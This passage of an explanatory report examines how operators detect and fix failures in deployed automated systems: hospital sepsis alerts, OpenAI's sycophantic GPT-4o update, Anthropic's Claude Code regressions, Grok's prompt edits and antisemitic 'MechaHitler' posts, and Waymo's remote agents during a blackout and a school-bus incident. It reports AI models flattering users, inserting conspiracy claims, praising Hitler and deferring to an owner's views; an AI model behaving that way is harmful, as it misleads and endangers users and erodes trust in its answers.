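Michigan's decision required fairly little technology. Nurses complained, a committee listened, and someone turned off the alerts. The 24-hospital analysis came more than a year later. A small hospital with no data scientists could respond to a sudden flood of alerts the same way, if its nurses knew where to complain and the person who received the complaint had the power to act.

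Detecting slower failures takes more staff, because a hospital has to check thousands of its own records and cannot rely on another hospital's results. Michigan Medicine describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022, in which the accuracy of Epic's model varied from one hospital to the next. Sepsis is also only one of the predictions to check. According to University of Michigan's *Dr. Singh and Collaborators Find Private Health Prediction Model Performing Poorly*, Epic has 20 proprietary algorithms.

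Duke and Michigan are large academic centres. Sendak and colleagues estimate that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly a year's work for four people, not counting the students and trainees who helped. They warn that hospitals without similar expertise may face extra costs. Buying a finished product avoids most of the development work, but someone at the hospital still has to check whether it is accurate there.

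Both cases are more than six years old, and recent evidence suggests that upkeep is still difficult. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* lists governance, safety and the resources needed to sustain a system among the main barriers to using AI for sepsis. It cites a study in which 21 leaders at 15 US medical centres found the work complex and resource-intensive, and met more distrust of machine-learning tools than of simple rules.

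Those leaders had all helped to introduce such tools, so they are likely to come from better-prepared hospitals. Fifteen centres are also a tiny sample compared with the more than 4,000 health systems whose quality the US government assesses, and the interviews cannot show how many of those have a committee like Michigan's. Researchers could find out by asking each hospital which alerts it has switched off, who first complained, and how long the decision took.

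## Chatbot changes at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all made fairly small changes that altered how their chatbots answered very large numbers of people, and all three later published explanations. Unlike the nurses at Michigan, who could complain about sepsis alerts to people in their own hospital with the power to switch them off, chatbot users can only press a feedback button or post on social media and hope that somebody at the company connects the complaint with a recent change.

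### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In spring 2025, most people who opened ChatGPT got GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that to update the model, engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined the promising ones into a new version. The April version included changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations.

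In one part of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, each reply receives a score, and high-scoring replies become more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal strongly affects how the model behaves.

OpenAI's April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the frank reply scores higher. If user approval makes up 40 per cent of the total, the frank reply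 gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the model learns to flatter.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that people who tried this version, known inside the company as HH, were more likely to come back every day. The rate at which users returned had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

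The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's postmortem understates what its staff had noticed. Either way, the team could advise against the launch but not prevent it, and the company went ahead because the test users liked the new version.

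OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. Its published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for not having one.

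OpenAI began releasing HH, an update to ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once about its flattery. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Staff watched the feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

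The previous version, GG, dated from late March and had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not go back further than GG because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August, OpenAI addressed the problem more fully with GPT-5, a new default model that was less likely to validate whatever users believed. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases were not confined to the few days when HH was in use, and the count does not establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused.

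In October 2025 Turley told all employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. By then, customers could choose a friendlier personality. Staff who wanted a less flattering chatbot therefore still had to argue against the kind of measure on which HH had done well in April.

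### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

Anthropic's difficulties with Claude Code in March and April 2026 began when the company chose to make a medium level of reasoning the default. Some users had complained that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and the company's tests suggested that medium reasoning was much faster for most tasks and only slightly less capable. Anthropic made a second change before reversing the first, and a third nine days after the reversal.

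| Change | In use | Purpose | Why Anthropic's checks did not prevent the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Tests showed only a slight loss, which the company accepted |
| Deletion of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper and faster return to idle sessions | The bug appeared only after an hour's idleness, and two experiments hid it |
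| Limit on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Less text from a wordy new model | The tests in use showed no loss |

The second change had a bug. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation, so that later steps can take account of why the model made earlier edits to a program. Anthropic's servers also keep recent material in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper. Once a session has been idle for a while, the cached copy is gone, and the servers have to process the whole conversation again when the session resumes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained that in a very long session this could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance.

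Engineers therefore wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the program kept deleting it at every turn until the session ended. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices. Each deletion also prevented the servers from using the cache, so the change probably cost customers money instead of saving it as intended. Anthropic believes the cache problem is why customers' allowances ran out faster than expected.

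The faulty code got through several reviews by people and software, as well as automated tests and trials by staff. Many employees were using a version built for testing new features instead of the one customers had. An internal experiment also affected how messages queued. An unrelated change to the display of reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later ran its AI reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

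The system prompt's length limit was 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time (ablation). One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A drop that small is easy to miss. Suppose Claude passes 80 per cent of 500 coding tasks before a change and 77 per cent afterwards. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/500 + 0.77 × 0.23/500), or about 2.6 percentage points, so the three-point drop could easily be chance. Anthropic would need about 1,500 tasks for a drop of that size to be twice the standard error.

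Customers had to press for an explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later described some changes as made for users' benefit. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before changing code towards editing straight away, which fits the causes Anthropic eventually identified. In its postmortem, Anthropic says that users' feedback and specific examples allowed it to find and fix the faults.

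Some customers suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power. The company told Nolan that its infrastructure was under strain but that the faults had specific technical causes. Both explanations could be true, because all three changes aimed to reduce how much the model thought, reread or wrote, which would have saved computing power as well as customers' time and allowances. The public evidence is not enough to tell which of these savings mattered most to the people who approved the changes.

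### Faults in the serving computers, and the delay at cloud partners

The earlier faults, in August and September 2025, were in the systems that run Claude, so restoring an old prompt would not have helped. One fault, which began on 5 August, sent a small share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The share grew from 29 August and, InfoQ reports, reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second fault corrupted some answers, and a third came from a compiler, the software that translates the model's program for a particular chip. Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For privacy reasons, its engineers also had limited access to customers' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. Anthropic said, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that this protected users but kept engineers from examining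 the conversations they needed.

Customers can also reach Claude through Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, cloud services that offer models from several companies, but the repair reached those services much later. According to FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic corrected the faulty routing on 4 September but did not finish doing so on Vertex AI until 16 September or on Bedrock until 18 September. The company has not publicly explained the delay, which probably arose because it runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and has to check every infrastructure change on all of them. Anthropic closed the incident in its public log on 17 September, a day before it finished the Bedrock repair. The log covered only the company's own services, so a Bedrock customer who relied on it could have thought the problem was fixed.

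### Grok's prompt edits in February and May 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. When people tag Grok in a post on X, it replies publicly, so others can see its mistakes.

In February 2025 users discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI left the prompt open to view. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Staff removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved.

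Removing the line may not have restored Grok's earlier behaviour. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. This suggests the company had other ways to influence the answers, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about these methods.

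On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball, pets and television. Courts and researchers reject the claim that such a genocide is happening. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, documented the behaviour on X that day. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, got the same kind of answer whatever she asked, and told Newsday that someone seemed to have "hard-coded" it. The remarks stopped within hours, and many of the replies were deleted. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

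xAI then announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3.15 on Wednesday morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review of prompt edits. VentureBeat reports that xAI did not name the person or explain how the edit got past the review. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

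Whoever edited Grok in May was technically able to do so without permission, if xAI is right. OpenAI's Model Behavior team was allowed to object to HH but could not block its release. At both companies, the people who noticed a problem before the public did, or who could have noticed one, did not decide what the public received.

### The Hitler posts of July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July, less than two months after promising the safeguards, xAI changed Grok's published prompt to say that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) reports that users noticed a shift to the right, which one outside expert traced to a change in the prompt. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), some of the Nazi references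 came without prompting from users.

The company attributed the episode to a different change. Its full statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, describes an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that prepares what the model receives. The update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and tested the instructions to find which were responsible. They blamed three: one not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and one to reply like a human and be engaging. With these instructions, Grok went along with the hate speech when a thread was full of it.

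Staff switched the bot off on X at 3.13 pm, after about sixteen hours. According to the company, they then deleted the old instructions, restructured the entire system and simulated the conversations that had triggered the bot's behaviour. The same underlying model kept running in xAI's other services.

Some observers doubted that a few lines of text could have had this effect. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, argued that a similar line would not have done the same to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had also retrained the model. Musk gave several explanations. In one post he blamed a "system prompt regression" that let users manipulate Grok, as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports. In another, quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he said he had spent several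 hours on the prompt but found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Nobody at xAI had more authority than Musk, but he couldn't get the behaviour he wanted by editing the prompt, which was the quickest tool to use.

The May safeguards did not prevent any of this. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* notes that publishing the prompt helped outsiders follow the edits. But the lines that xAI blamed came from a code update, and the company had not expected them, so people reading the published prompt would have had little warning. There is also no public evidence of what the round-the-clock team did. The update went live late at night, and staff noticed the replies in the morning, but the bot ran for at least three more hours. xAI wrote that it normally tests Grok before releasing changes, but did not say whether the code update had gone through those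 tests. It promised additional monitoring and pre-release checks.

### Rogue employees or the owner's preferences?

If xAI's accounts are accurate, the February and May edits were failures of access control, because two people were able to change a public chatbot without approval. But both edits also suited Musk, since the first shielded him from criticism and the second raised a subject he often posted about. Critics therefore suspected that his views, more than rogue employees, explained the repeated incidents with Grok.

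The best evidence for this comes from a New York Times analysis of edits that xAI had approved. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions using system prompts from different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* recounts that some changes followed complaints from Musk. In June he objected to an answer about right-wing violence and promised to fix it. By 6 July the prompt called for "politically incorrect" answers, and Grok associated the left with more violent incidents. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. In another case, Musk disliked Grok's answer that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation and promised to "fix that by morning". WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's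 concerns.

The same analysis shows limits to the owner's influence. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Some of Musk's influence may not have required an instruction. Users found that Grok 4, the model released after the Hitler posts, looked up Musk's opinions when they asked what it thought. xAI said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the model was trying to align itself with the company, and that staff had adjusted the prompt to mitigate this.

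The two explanations may describe different events. The Times analysis is good evidence that Musk's complaints shaped approved changes in the summer, but it does not show that he ordered the edits in February or May. An owner who can have the prompt changed openly has little need to evade his own company's review. An employee who has seen the owner complain publicly might also guess what he would like and act without asking, which is consistent with Babuschkin's account of a change that an employee "thought would help". Outsiders would need xAI's record of who made each edit and the messages around it to settle the matter, and the company has published neither.

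### Users as detectors

| Change | Who made it | Who noticed | First mitigation | Further repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI, under the head of ChatGPT | Some testers before launch, then users | New system prompt after about three days | Rollback, then a new model in August |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Anthropic, which names no team | Users | On-screen notices about the reasoning setting | Reversals after 34, 15 and 4 days |
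| Grok, February 2025 | An employee, according to xAI | Users who read the prompt | Removal of the line once users reported it | None announced |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone xAI has not named | Users and a journalist | Earlier prompt restored | Published prompts, promised checks and monitoring |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI, through a code update | Users and xAI's staff | Switch-off after 16 hours | Old instructions deleted and system rebuilt |

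Users often detect faults before staff do because there are so many more users. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, staff who hold 500 test conversations have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it, while a million user conversations will produce it about 100 times. Companies rely on users to find such faults. On the day of the Hitler posts, a message from Grok's own account, quoted by thezvi, referred to xAI "being made aware of the content" and credited X's millions of users with helping it find problems quickly.

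Users notice some faults more easily than others, however. Grok's offensive replies were public, and anyone could take a screenshot. A programmer using Claude Code sees only her own sessions and may blame poor results on her instructions or bad luck. That may help explain why xAI acted within hours while Anthropic took weeks, although the faults also differed in seriousness and in how hard they were to trace. Companies that run Claude Code automatically may have nobody watching. One commenter quoted by InfoQ warned that a drop in quality can then go unnoticed until three tasks later.

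Flattery is especially hard for users to report because many enjoy it. The people in OpenAI's A/B test preferred HH, and the objections after the launch came from the most vocal users. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. These emails were an early warning, but they read like praise. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. The people whom the chatbot harmed most may have been among the least likely to complain.

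### Changes too small for a safety review

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and most of them used a single default personality. But OpenAI considered the April update fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It published system cards, its public reports on safety testing, only for big new launches. It tested models that might be at the frontier of capability for severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a friendlier version of GPT-4o was unlikely to raise concern in those tests.

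The changes at Anthropic and xAI were even further removed from formal safety review. Anthropic changed settings, code and a line of text about the length of answers, all around models it had already released. xAI blamed code that it described as independent of its language model. In May, it had missed its own deadline for publishing a final safety framework. The companies' frameworks for severe risks concern whether to develop or release a model, so they would not ordinarily cover a line about the length of answers.

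OpenAI responded by promising to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. That would have given the Model Behavior team's objection much more weight in April. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. Such promises deserve some caution. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous monitoring after the faults of 2025, and that about six months later its tests missed new faults, though in a different part of the system.

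A full review of every small change would also slow down repairs. OpenAI could reduce the flattery on a Sunday night because a system prompt is quick to edit, and Anthropic has used the same method. According to Platformer, the software writer Drew Breunig examined a 17,000-word prompt for Claude and found many "hotfixes", short passages apparently added to correct problems found after release. If engineers had to wait for a full set of tests before adding a hotfix, users would be left with the known fault in the meantime. Anthropic's postmortem does not specify whether engineers may skip the new tests in an emergency, or who would approve this.

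## Remote staff behind driverless taxis

Grok stopped posting when xAI switched it off on X in July 2025, but a driverless taxi that stops is still in the road, and someone may have to move it before an ambulance can pass. At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the first help for a stuck car usually comes from remote assistance agents at centres in the United States and the Philippines, who respond to its requests for guidance.

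### How a car gets an answer

The car starts the exchange with a remote agent, because agents do not watch particular vehicles. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The car's software sends a question, such as which lane the cones close, and keeps processing sensor data. Waymo's system passes the question to an available agent certified for that kind of request.

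The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the feeds to see how the situation arose. She can answer the question, mark a lane as closed or ask the car to use a particular lane. In the hardest cases she can propose a path. The software checks her input against current conditions and can follow, delay or reject it. Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to ride into its path. The agent then returns to a pool and takes the next request.

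According to the letter, agents take seconds on average to answer, and the software settles the vast majority of its questions before an agent replies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. A separate Event Response Team, which works only in the United States, deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing.

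The average of 43 cars per agent is a poor guide to how well agents can respond to an emergency in one city. Some cars are parked at any given moment, and agents can take only the kinds of request they are certified to handle. The response depends on how many qualified agents are free when many cars send the same request.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the software sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that the car could proceed, and the car waited until the agent did. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes this check as a precaution from the company's early deployment.

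Two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state agencies that regulate robotaxis, together give a fairly detailed picture of what remote staff do. Waymo (2026) gave its account in January, and the city replied in February with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some signals go dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
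| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests to agents rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car blocks its route and delays it by 40 minutes |
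| 5.32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles |
| 5.53 pm | A dispatcher trying to have that car removed is still on hold |
| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and tries to park its cars or return them to depots |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some cars stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco explains, so some reports were wrong to say that more than 1,500 cars had stalled. The total also includes ordinary delays such as congestion, so it overstates how often cars were stuck at dark signals. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

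At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, officials and Waymo discussed the cars that had not resumed driving. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says people had to retrieve at least 63 of them. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED for *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) that the company's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 and first responders moved two. The city's written records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents, and the city believes this is an undercount because responders had more urgent work than filling in reports.

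Waymo's phone line for first responders was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, Mayor Daniel Lurie then phoned a Waymo chief executive and asked the company to remove the cars immediately. Neither filing says when he called, so it is unclear whether the call prompted the suspension. The mayor had also stepped in on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the line five times without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after he sent a text message.

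### How a backlog grows

Waymo at first attributed some of the delays to the blackout's effect on local connectivity, but in its January filing it attributed them to the number of requests. A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly waiting times can rise when requests arrive faster than staff answer them.

Suppose 20 agents are free to answer questions about dark signals and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can give 40 answers a minute. On an ordinary evening 30 requests a minute arrive, and nobody waits long. In a blackout the number rises to 50. If *λ* is the number of requests per minute and *μ* the number of answers, the backlog after *t* minutes is

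(*λ* − *μ*)*t* = (50 − 40)*t* = 10*t*.

A new request then waits 10*t*/40 minutes. After eight minutes the wait is two minutes, long enough for the state to count it as a stoppage. After twenty minutes the queue holds 200 cars and the wait is five minutes. Even if requests then fall back to 30 a minute, agents need another twenty minutes to clear the queue. If requests stayed at 50 a minute, adding five agents at the twenty-minute mark would only keep the queue from growing.

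The real queue would have behaved differently, because some cars resolve their questions while they wait and a waiting car may not send a second request. Other effects lengthen delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures of the blackout showed robotaxis blocking one another. If an agent answers the car at the back of a jam first, the cars ahead still block it. Smith suspected, without inside knowledge, that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests had added to the delay.

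At the hearing, supervisors asked whether it was sensible to rely on agents in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, replied that their location had made no difference that night. Jain is probably right, since a signal from the Philippines takes only about a tenth of a second longer than one from Michigan or Arizona, while the cars waited for minutes. The number of agents mattered much more, but Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of agents to cars or say how many staff the company had added since.

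A company can also reduce the number of questions. Zoox, a rival robotaxi firm, wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. Waymo has mainly changed its software. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and the company can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. That should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but it also means fewer human checks at dark junctions. It would help less if an earthquake produced many different kinds of question at once.

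### Why stopping in the road was not safe

Waiting is a sensible precaution for one car at a junction, because a wrong decision to drive on could kill someone and a minute's delay does little harm. But when many cars in the same part of a city follow the same rule, they obstruct the people dealing with the emergency. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six incidents of any kind on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved stalled Waymo cars in the way of public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late.

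When a driverless car cannot finish a trip, it should reach a stable state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over. Smith wants the industry's definition to include a minimum standard. A system at level 4 of the usual six-level scale is supposed to reach this state without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. The EU's AI Act does not define "safe state", but for a robotaxi it would at least have to be out of the way of traffic.

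Pulling over can also be dangerous. In 2023 a vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from another company, Cruise. After the collision, the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian while trying to reach the side of the road. A rule that always favours stopping, or always favours clearing the lane, will therefore sometimes cause harm.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets. The city's busiest two hours for reports began just after Waymo stopped offering rides. The company told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to depots in waves, but cars already stuck at junctions still needed a tow truck, a firefighter or an answer from remote staff.

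### Who could stop the fleet, and who could move one car

Waymo suspended its whole San Francisco service but has not named the person who gave the order. It has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call. The city had no access to the cars and little legal power over them, because state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The city's emergency staff messaged companies to avoid the area of the 5.32 pm fire, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire vehicle there. City departments later proposed feeding such messages directly into Waymo's software. At the hearing, the company's incident-response manager would not commit to this.

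Several people could move a single car, with different tools.

| Who | What they can do | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance agent | Answer the car's question or propose a path | The request is in a queue, or the software rejects the advice |
| Event Response Team | Prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour | The tool is only for rare cases; by February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training |
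| Waymo's roadside crew | Drive the car away by hand or have it towed | The crew has to get through the same traffic |
| Police officer or firefighter | Direct the car with hand signals, or drive it once the company releases control | Nobody answers the telephone, or the crew has more urgent work |

Advice from remote staff can be enough to move a car. After a Waymo vehicle hit a student in Santa Monica and stopped in its lane, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Tesla's remote staff have more direct control. As a last resort, they may take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. This could clear a junction sooner, but it makes the car's safety depend on the remote driver and a reliable connection.

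### The school bus in Austin

The agents in San Francisco answered too late, but in Austin, Texas, an agent answered promptly and was wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident. At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so.

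Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo relies on the software to reject unsafe advice. This probably works best when an agent suggests a path, because the car can check the path against the cyclists and obstacles its sensors detect. The question about the bus concerned something the software could not determine with confidence, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer. The car had correctly stopped before the agent's reply led it to drive on when it should have stayed stopped.

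The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain why the agent gave that answer. The school district had already reported similar violations, at least 19 since the start of the school year according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo had notified regulators on 10 December 2025 of a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars, but the update did not prevent the January incident. The NTSB later began investigating another incident, from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

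### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote staff. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven refused to say how often staff intervene. Waymo was the only one with agents overseas, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one.

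Waymo replied that its agents give advice and do not steer, brake or drive. It treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret and argues that a raw count would mislead, because the software resolves most requests itself. Its public totals allow only a loose estimate. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, during which the cars drive about 4 million miles, or 340 miles per agent hour. If agents worked without pause and took 30 seconds per answer, they could answer about one request every three miles. The true rate is presumably lower, but it cannot be calculated from these figures.

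Describing agents as advisers is accurate in that they don't steer, but it understates their influence on whether a car moves. Cars in San Francisco waited for confirmation, and the car in Austin drove on after receiving an answer. The engineer Phil Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the useful question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Markey (2026) concedes, in a letter asking the federal road-safety regulator to investigate, that remote staff may be an important backup.

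Markey's report is less convincing about transmission delays. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But most of these companies do not drive their cars remotely, and the report acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous when staff only give advice. Each stop that Waymo logged in the blackout lasted at least 400 times as long as these delays. The report also raises the possibility that the Austin agent saw outdated video or lacked an American licence, though the lack of a licence seems unlikely because the agent worked in Michigan.

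The companies' letters describe working conditions in the control rooms only in outline. Aurora's staff, who assist driverless trucks, work 12-hour shifts, while a typical shift at Tesla has 7.5 hours of active work. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and speed, and an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification until retrained. The auditing firm TÜV SÜD spent several days observing one of Waymo's centres in 2025 and, by Waymo's account, found that its practices matched the industry's guidelines. That audit checked compliance, but independent fieldwork like Orr's with photocopier technicians could show whether agents hurry when the queue is long, and what they do when the video is unclear but the car is waiting for a yes or no.

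### New rules on telephones, plans and freeways

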